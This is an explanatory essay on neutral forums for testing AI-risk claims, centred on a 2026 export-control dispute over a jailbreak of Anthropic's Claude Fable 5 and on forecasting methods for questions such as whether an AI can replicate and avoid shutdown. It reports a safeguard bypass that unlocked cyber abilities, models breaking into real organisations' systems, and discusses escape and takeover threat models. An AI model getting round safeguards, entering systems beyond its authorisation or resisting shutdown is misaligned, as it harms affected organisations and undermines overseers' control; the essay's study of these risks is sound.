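# Public forums for testing competing claims about AI risk

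## What is disputed about AI risk, and where the disputes are heard now

Experts, companies and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is. They dispute questions ranging from what current products can do to how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and each side mostly relies on evidence it has gathered and judged itself. Procedures such as panels of forecasters, research projects that opponents design together, public hearings and standing scientific assessments could put opposing claims to the same test, but few of them exist for AI. The US government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, used none of them when they disagreed in June 2026 over whether a newly released model was safe to leave on the market.

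### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a single underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had "made safe for general use", went to the general public with strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Both were frontier models, among the most capable in existence at the time. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

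A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. It described a jailbreak, the industry's term for a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed and up to $20 billion more pledged, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. It also supplies most of Anthropic's computing and competes with it for corporate customers. Because a ban would hurt Amazon as an investor but help it as a competitor, knowing that the finding came from Amazon is little help in judging it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. It remains unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

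The administration described the finding as grave and the company as careless. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the problem. The outlet also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, despite what Anthropic told them by phone.

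Anthropic said the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other models on the market could find them without any bypass. Anthropic tested this over the next two weeks and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker might exploit a flaw, and Anthropic reported that every model it tried could do the same. Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests itself, and it reported the results in two sentences.

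The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or remove the model and that "Dario refused". The source close to Anthropic denied any refusal.

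The government published no evidence. Bloomberg's reporters obtained the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and wrote in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. Reuters' reporters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), found a partial reason in officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models. The two readings are compatible because Lutnick named the users he feared but did not say what the model had done to make them dangerous. Anthropic said that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. Press reports said a China-linked group was suspected of having already used it, but they rest on anonymous sources, as The Next Web's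 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautioned. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it.

The role of the government's technical staff is less clear. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, took questions about the order at a House budget hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to. The decision "wasn't based on a phone call", he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, but he did not say what CAISI had examined before 12 June or what it had concluded. CAISI's later role is clearer, though only from Anthropic's account, which says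 that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and their replacement and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the safeguards in place on 12 June, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the order its own department had just issued over their failure.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again, which opened it to more than 100 US companies and agencies. He did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. In the letter withdrawing them, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards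 for future releases, and report malicious activity. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold (2026) in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

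The order lasted eighteen days. In a letter of 3 August, five senators complained that the parties had negotiated the outcome "outside of public view" (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but worried that companies and allies who cannot predict a shutdown will avoid relying on American models and turn to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the order, which is suggestive at best. Nobody ever ruled on how serious the finding had been. Commerce lifted its controls without publishing a technical reason for imposing or removing them, and Anthropic repaired the fault but continued to call it minor.

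While the models were still offline, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, drew a general lesson from the standoff: "we have no neutral way to settle it".

### Four kinds of claim

Disputes about AI risk involve at least four kinds of claim, and evidence bears on each differently.

Some disputes are about what a current model can do, such as whether the bypass gave users of Fable 5 anything they could not get elsewhere. That question is fairly easy to test. Someone with the Amazon report and access to a dozen models could give each model the same tasks and compare the results, probably within days. The tester would still have to choose a standard for judging the results. Anthropic compared the flagged behaviour with what rival models do freely, while officials seem to have compared it with what Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to prevent.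 These standards can lead to different conclusions, because a bypass can defeat the safeguards without giving an attacker anything new.

Other claims concern what models will do within a few years. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that security experts who protested against the order argued that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best American ones by only months. If they are right, taking an American model off the market gains little time. Anthropic predicted that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Because that prediction has no date, no observation could count against it. Tests on today's models cannot settle claims about later ones, so people have to wait or ask forecasters, and either way the claim needs a date.

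People also dispute how likely a catastrophe is this century, usually meaning an existential one, in which humanity goes extinct or suffers a collapse from which it never recovers. Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sorted the feared routes into three groups in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. These were accidents, where a system acts against its makers' intentions; misuse, for instance by terrorists who want a new pathogen; and structural disruption, as when an AI system that can locate a rival's nuclear forces upsets the balance of deterrence. She was dismissive of talk of "God-like AI", comparing it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had discussed that possibility in print, but it did not happen. One false alarm is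 weak evidence about the next, though, and Omaar acknowledged that the absence of a catastrophe does not entitle policymakers to ignore potential risks. Because the century cannot be repeated to measure how often catastrophe occurs, any evidence must be indirect, and people who start with very different estimates can read the same test results without moving closer to agreement.

People also disagree about what risk is acceptable. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new releases. Commerce acted as though the recall was justified. No experiment can settle this, because they disagree about how much danger the benefits are worth. Anthropic makes such judgments itself whenever it tunes a classifier. It set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many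 requests that are probably innocent in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and it tightened them further after June, although users had already complained.

In actual disputes, people mix these claims. Sacks objected that a company known for its concern with safety was defending itself by "saying the jailbreak isn't serious". His objection was partly factual, since he thought the jailbreak was serious, but he also thought a safety company should have acted anyway. A perfect test of the jailbreak would have settled the factual question, but Amodei and Sacks could have agreed on every result and still disagreed about the recall.

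### Question, evidence and verdict

A neutral forum is a procedure for testing conflicting claims under rules fixed in advance, where neither side controls the question, the evidence or the verdict.

Whoever chooses the question can settle a dispute before anyone has looked at the evidence. In June, the two sides in the dispute over Fable 5 each pressed the question whose answer suited them. One question was whether researchers had got round the model's safeguards. They had, and Anthropic spent part of the following two weeks closing the gap. The other was whether the researchers had reached anything that other models withhold. According to Anthropic's tests, they had not. Nobody had the job of choosing between the questions, so both sides could claim that the facts supported them.

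Whoever controls the evidence decides what others may see. Amazon wrote the report and the government acted on it. Anthropic reviewed a document it believed was the basis of the order. According to Techzine, Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, says she is the only outside expert to have read the report. The model's developer holds the model itself, the records of its use and the results of internal tests, so outsiders can examine only what the developer lets them see.

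The verdict is the answer to the question, which is separate from the decision about what to do next. Commerce issued both at once on 12 June and reversed only the decision on 30 June. The definition doesn't require a forum to have power over anyone, so a forum can give only a verdict and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it.

The condition about rules matters because a party that picks the test after seeing the results will pick one that it passes. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, under which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. The executive order also provided for a clearinghouse, which, as The Decoder noted, did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. Officials still faulted the company for not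 waiting. The rules were unfinished, but multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that this release would be the first test case under the executive order.

### The venues in use

Most public argument about AI risk takes place in a few settings. The table shows who controls each part of the procedure in each. The Senate's AI Insight Forums have ended, but they are the closest the US legislature has come to a venue for addressing catastrophic risk specifically.

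| Venue | Question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The company | The company, with some results from outside testers | The company |
| Legislative hearings | The committee | The witnesses and their employers | Nobody; each member draws a conclusion |
| Senate AI Insight Forums (2023) | The convening senators | The invited participants | Nobody in public |
| Open letters | The drafters | The drafters | The signatories |
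| Government testing institutes | The institute and its government | The company grants access; the institute runs the tests | The institute reports; officials decide |
| Expert panels | Whoever appoints the panel | Mostly published research | The panel |

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a long document on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on launch day, and two days later the company posted corrections, including to several figures that carried the wrong model's name. Anthropic deserves credit for listing its errors, but it decides what counts as an error, and outsiders have limited means to find others. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from a Norwegian research institute, found that some headline results depend on internal testing frameworks,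 proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public version of the model does not offer. The reviewers added that the same is true across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points, such as whether a model had seen test questions during training. The card also contains results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, so it gives readers some independent evidence, though Anthropic is the publisher.

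An advantage of hearings is that witnesses must answer in public. Without the July budget hearing, it might still be only a rumour that no other department had reviewed the Fable 5 order. But the committee members had no technical evaluation and could not compel one on the spot, so they learned about the process and nothing about the bypass. Hearings are also limited by who testifies. On 4 June, days before the Fable 5 release, a House subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity. The witnesses listed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) included a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), the chief executive of a security company and a policy analyst. Such a panel can inform legislators well enough, but its members testify in turn on the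 points they came to make, and no one has to specify what would change their mind.

The format works worst for the largest question. At a session documented by Rep. Min's office, Representative Eli Crane asked the experts and industry leaders whether any of them believed that the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". They stressed that the technology's capabilities were vast and growing fast, and urged lawmakers to be thoughtful and well informed. The question was fair, but Crane would have learned very little from a yes or no without each panellist's reasons and some idea of how accurate their earlier predictions had been.

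Legislators can also question companies by letter, but they then depend on the recipient to answer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Rep. Casar's office published a letter to the company that called for hearings and a full investigation. The office also published a follow-up, in which the legislators repeated a question that Anthropic's reply had not addressed, about whether anyone had noticed odd activity in the test environments before 23 July. They put some of their hope in METR, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests). Anthropic had committed to working with METR on an independent review.

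In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young convened the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed-door meetings somewhere between hearings and seminars. One was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Privacy may have made the discussion franker, but it also meant that the public could judge it only from what participants chose to release, such as Omaar's written statement. Omaar accurately described the senators' problem. Some experts warned of disaster and others dismissed it, and policymakers, who could not know which group was right, would have to "sift through the noise". The forums let the senators hear from experts but gave them no method for deciding which ones to believe.

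She suggested a new institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human ability across all kinds of tasks), build tests for it, invite companies to take part, and plan in advance whom to alert if a system passed. People would then have agreed on what counts as artificial general intelligence before arguing over whether a system had reached it, but they could still have disagreed about the likelihood of catastrophe, because whether such a system has arrived is a separate question from how dangerous it is.

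An open letter can quickly show that an official position lacks support among people who know the subject. Two days after the Fable 5 order, more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed one, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They asked Commerce to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. Their main argument was that Anthropic's models are good at finding software flaws, but not uniquely good. If Moussouris is right that only she had read the Amazon report, nearly all of them signed without seeing the evidence. This weakens their case only somewhat, because they knew from their own work what other models can do, and Anthropic's later tests also supported their argument. But a letter records only those who agree, so it doesn't show how many experts declined to sign, or why.

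Government testing institutes come closest to a forum for claims about present models. They employ people who can run the tests, they see models before release, and they do not sell models. Anthropic reported that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Two weaknesses became apparent in June. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it belongs to one of the parties in any dispute between Commerce and a company, however honest its staff are. Its opinion of the safeguards also reached the public through a company blog post. AISI is not part of Commerce, but it had no standing in an American export-control decision.

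Under the executive order, giving the government early access to models is voluntary for companies, at least formally. When a congressman asked how the government would bring in the next laboratory if it were less cooperative, Kessler answered that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer that hears this may cooperate more readily with the testers but may also be more guarded about what it lets them find.

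Expert panels deal least with individual companies. The best known, the UN's scientific panel on AI and the group behind the International AI Safety Report, summarise research for governments at large and do not rule on products. Omaar reported in 2023 that critics were already objecting to such panels on the grounds that AI safety research is young and thin, so a panel that seeks agreement might produce a brittle agreement. The objection is strongest for claims about catastrophe, where a panel has few direct observations to summarise.

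### How far the complaint holds

The Washington Examiner article was right about the June dispute. There was no procedure in which Anthropic and Commerce had both given up control of the question, the evidence and the verdict, and they ended the matter by negotiating. But the complaint goes too far as a description of the whole field. The article also said that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it, which underrates existing outside testing. There are competent testers, and there are panels and committees with the power to question officials. The June dispute lacked three more specific things: an agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, someone outside both parties to apply it, and a duty to publish the finding. Anthropic conceded that the scale was missing when it wrote that developers have no agreed standard for which findings to treat as urgent and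 governments have none for when to act.

Some of the shortage was a matter of choice. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They pointed out that export law prescribes an interagency process with public notice for identifying an emerging technology, and asked whether Commerce had followed it. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the bodies that prepared them, and any evidence that Commerce had judged other models by the same standard. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Kessler explained that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

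In the department's defence, an official who believes that a dangerous tool is in circulation cannot wait for public comment, and so has reason to act first and test afterwards. Anthropic ran its comparison in eighteen days, and a body with no stake in the result could have repeated it in the same time. The need for secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because the details of a working bypass would help attackers. An evaluator could address this by publishing how severe the finding was and keeping the method confidential.

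Proposals to fill the gap have since come from both sides. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a framework that would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain it

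If Anthropic's tests are sound, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, so the choice of criteria favours Anthropic's side of the June argument. That doesn't make it a bad criterion, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to freely available tools adds little danger. But developers and their cloud suppliers are drafting the framework, and Anthropic intends to use the scores to calibrate its own response, so the companies would still be the judges, though by criteria set in advance.

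The five senators focused on what the framework leaves out. They asked the administration for its public criteria for restricting a model and for the role of independent experts in testing. They also wanted companies to have a rebuttal process with notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal, and they wanted Congress to put it into law. Anthropic had also asked for a statutory process. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected more rules on model releases. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reported that Kessler presented the temporary controls as a step toward objective, government-wide standards.

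All of these proposals deal with the abilities of a finished model, which can at least be given to a tester. Legislatures and the officials who answer to them would still have to choose what risk is acceptable, though better evidence would inform their choice. There is no model or log to inspect for claims about the pace of progress over the next few years or the chance of catastrophe this century. A forum on those claims has to rely on people's judgments, and its neutrality depends on how it words the questions and whom it asks.

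## Turning a dispute into questions that can be answered

People can argue indefinitely over the claim that AI will escape human control, because it has no date and nobody has agreed what an escape would look like. Before a forum can test the claim, someone has to rewrite it as a question that can be answered. They need to separate the disputed facts from the values, define the terms, write down what would count as a yes, set a deadline, and check that the answer would change somebody's mind.

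### Facts and values

The claim combines a forecast that people will lose the power to overrule AI systems with an implied judgment that this would be a disaster. Someone who expects humanity to hand its decisions to wise and trustworthy machines might accept the forecast and welcome the result, and no test could show that they were wrong to welcome it. If disputes about AI risk were mainly about values, there would be little point in writing forecasting questions about them.

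Values seem to play a fairly small part in disputes about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where opposing arguments diverge, using transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series on which many AI researchers have appeared. They had several language models break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. About 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims and 26% were about forecasts. Present facts accounted for 19% and value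 judgments for 11%, both less than their share of the premises would predict.

One pair in the study, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, disagreed about this claim. LeCun, an AI researcher, considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. They also disagree about whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when there may be no second chance.

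A map of this kind can replace much of the early work of finding out what opponents disagree about, and it can include people who would never agree to meet. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also traced the dispute largely to different expectations about AI and society, but that project needed eight weeks with 22 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran it in 2023.

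The map can't replace a direct exchange between opponents. The podcast guests never answered one another, so the map still includes any difference that a minute's clarification would have removed. Koçak and her co-authors did not judge whether any premise was true. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that shows only that the models accurately captured what the guests argued. The guests also didn't attach probabilities to their premises, so a reader can't tell which premise would change a guest's conclusion if it proved false, or by how much.

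### Definitions, conditions and a date

"Escape" has at least three meanings in this debate. A model can break into systems it isn't authorised to enter, as Anthropic's models did in the incidents the company disclosed in July 2026. It can keep running somewhere nobody can switch it off. Or AI systems can together acquire so much power that people can't take it back. The first has already happened, and the third may be impossible to recognise until it is too late. The second is a better subject for a test, and it matters to people who worry about catastrophe. METR has argued that if misaligned systems could replicate and resist shutdown, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

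The third meaning caused problems for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when AI would have displaced humans as the primary force determining what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 among participants worried about AI and 2450 among sceptics. In the comments on FRI's summary, one reader asked whether displacement included humans deferring to AI advisers that really did serve them, or humans slowly enhancing themselves until they became artificial. FRI replied that the wording allowed for benign cases of the first kind and was ambiguous about the second, and called the question "highly imperfect". Some of the 405-year gap may therefore come from different readings of the question.

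The same reader objected to the definition of existential catastrophe, on which the project depended. FRI counted extinction, or a collapse that held world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The reader estimated that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI. They expected that in a typical AI takeover the economy would boom and the AIs would keep some people alive, so the question would resolve as no even though humanity had permanently lost its future.

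FRI said it had wanted a broader definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. It had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median worried participant put the probability at 32% and the median sceptic at 1%, so the gap doesn't depend on whether a few people survive. But this question also covers only deaths, so it doesn't measure the risk of a takeover in which most people live.

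Once the terms are fixed, the question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a useful routine from another FRI project. The project's question writers drafted several versions of each question, then looked for false positives, in which the answer would be yes although the feared thing hadn't happened, and false negatives. They also considered how easy the answer would be to establish and how much effort a forecaster would need to understand the question.

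If a newspaper report is enough to settle whether an AI has escaped, an exaggerated headline could produce a false yes. If the criterion is that an AI is at large and nobody can stop it, a yes will come too late to be of much use. Requiring a finding by a competent outside evaluator avoids both problems, but it produces a false negative if nobody tests the right model.

The deadline requires a similar compromise, because it has to be near enough for the answer to inform decisions but far enough away for the answer to be in doubt. McCaslin and colleagues also adjusted thresholds that would have made a yes or a no almost certain, because people learn little from an answer they already expect.

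After these steps the original claim has become something like this:

> Before 2030, will METR or a similar group find that an AI system can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down?

FRI gave its participants a similar question. Neither a yes nor a no would prove whether AI will escape human control, so it is not yet clear how much either side would learn from the answer.

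### How much an answer is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind about the larger claim. Many reasonable questions fail that test. In data published by the Forecasting Research Institute, a participant under the alias Eve put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack killing or injuring at least a hundred people before 2030, but said that her 3% would stay the same if it happened, so the question was not a crux for her.

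A question is also not a crux merely because people disagree about its answer. In FRI's project, the median worried participant saw an 80% chance that the government would require tests of AI models before deployment, and the median sceptic saw 10%. Learning the answer would not have changed either one's view of AI risk. The same was true of the question of whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

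FRI measured the worth of a question in two ways. Value of information is how far, in expectation, learning the answer would move one forecaster's belief about the larger claim. To calculate it, FRI used a logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever actually happened. The value of information is the improvement in her score that she expects from learning the answer. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the crux question, then:

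VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here P(U|C) is the probability she would give to the catastrophe if the answer were yes, and D measures how far a new belief q is from an old belief p. If p and q are equal, as they were for Eve, D is zero. A question has the highest possible value if its answer reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and FRI reports the value of other questions as a percentage of that maximum.

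Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two forecasters, one concerned and one sceptical, each with their own crux. The last four rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes to the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
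| Weighted average of the two | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected shift, in percentage points | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| Value of information (base-10 logarithms) | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster's estimate has a 20% chance of dropping 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising 4.7. Each possibility contributes 3.76 points to the expected size of the shift, for a total of about 7.5. The sceptic's estimate would rise 2.37 points or fall 0.59, for an expected shift of about 0.95. In both cases the two possible estimates must average out to the starting one, because a forecaster who expected on balance to be more worried in 2030 would have reason to be more worried today.

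Measured in percentage points, the concerned forecaster's crux is worth about eight times as much as the sceptic's. But the sceptic was much less uncertain to begin with, and her crux would remove a larger share of her uncertainty. FRI chose the logarithmic measure because many of its forecasters worked with very small probabilities, and it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. That choice is defensible, though an official deciding how much to spend on prevention may care more about percentage points.

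The direction of the shift also differs. A yes would reassure the concerned forecaster, as solving a safety problem might, but would alarm the sceptic, as a demonstration of harm might. FRI's participants tended to differ in this way too. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Research that answered one group's questions would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

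The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters who disagree. FRI measures the current gap by how much each forecaster would gain, in log score, from adopting the other's view if the other were right. It then calculates the gap after a yes and after a no, averages the two weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts that average from the current gap. A positive value means the forecasters can expect the answer to bring them closer together, and a negative value means it will probably move them further apart.

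All of this depends on conditional forecasts, which are easy to misread. A participant might say she would be more worried about AI if Congress passed strict rules for it. She may only be assuming that something alarming must have happened to get them passed, without thinking the rules themselves harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants reasoned this way, so a forum should not read such answers as policy advice.

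### The METR question

Of the questions FRI tried, the one about METR's findings was expected to reduce the disagreement between the two camps the most. The median worried participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%. To find the effect on a typical disagreement, the researchers paired each worried participant with each sceptic and looked at the median pair. Those two forecasters differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of catastrophe, and learning the answer would be expected to reduce that difference to 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%.

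FRI's medians help explain why the effect is so small. After a yes, the median worried participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. After a no, the figures would be 22.78% and 0.10%. The sceptic's estimate would be ten times higher after a yes than after a no, which fits the sceptics' general view that demonstrations count for more than theory. Even after a yes, though, the two estimates would be 24 points apart.

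In principle, a single question could resolve far more of a dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice putting it at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and nearly all their disagreement will be gone. FRI's real participants also disagreed about what METR would find, but unlike Alice and Bob, they disagreed almost as much about what the finding would mean.

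A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. People can change their minds by a large amount, but they must consider such a change unlikely beforehand. FRI also asked about a series of AI-caused disasters with rising death tolls. The median sceptic would have moved from 0.10% to 1.30% if the disasters happened, but gave them only a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no value of information. A government might still want to watch for such disasters, since they would change sceptics' minds.

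There are also less mathematical reasons. Seventy years of the century will remain after 2030. People may also picture different events when they hear that the answer to a question is yes. Told that an AI resisted shutdown, a worried forecaster may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality. FRI also asked about each question separately, so nobody knows how much several surprising answers together would change people's minds.

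Some of the highest-scoring questions would be little help to a forum, because their answers depend on whether other people are persuaded, and a forum can't test AI risk by waiting for that. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions about world events, would change their minds about AI risk. The worried group put great weight on whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. These choices make sense, because when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have seen new evidence.

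As of October 2026, the METR question has a little over three years left, and Anthropic's break-ins do not settle it. Skill at breaking into systems might help an AI acquire resources, but a break-in alone doesn't show that a model can copy itself or survive an attempted shutdown. The question also requires a finding by METR or a similar group, and METR's review of the Anthropic incidents could provide one only if it examined those abilities. Whatever the answer, the break-ins may matter to sceptics who have been waiting for something to happen outside a laboratory.

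The wording may cause a dispute before then. The criteria require AI systems to be capable of "avoiding being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". A commenter on another posting of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary interpreted this in two ways. An AI might rent space from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone deleted an old one. Or it might have to break into secured computing clusters and run across them, which the commenter thought would take a team of human engineers. A model could pass the first test years before the second. If FRI's participants had different tests in mind when they made their forecasts, a yes will mean different things to them.

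A model's ability to avoid shutdown is also different from its inclination to do so. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has explained that the group wants to know whether a model can avoid shutdown when instructed to, not whether it would try without prompting. A question based on that standard could therefore be answered yes because of an obedient model, and no even if a model had tried to escape on its own and failed. Someone worried about loss of control would want to know about both ability and inclination, so it would be better to ask a separate question about each.

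These abilities are hard to test because nobody can responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it can be stopped. Evaluators have to rely on partial tasks and judgment. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues that tests must become more complex as models improve, and proposes long, realistic tasks in which people study what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded. In the project's first trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. This is some evidence of the persistence an escaping AI would need, but Apple wants apps in its store, so publishing one is much easier than evading an operator who is trying to switch the agent off.

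### Getting better questions from experts

In its other project, FRI looked for better questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. An interviewer first asked each participant for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000. The participant then named events that would substantially change that estimate, usually at three successive dates, and gave a new estimate for each event. The result was a conditional tree, a branching diagram in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

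The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, all superforecasters or people with a comparable record, first spent about a minute rating each one. The same eight then rated a shorter list, and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

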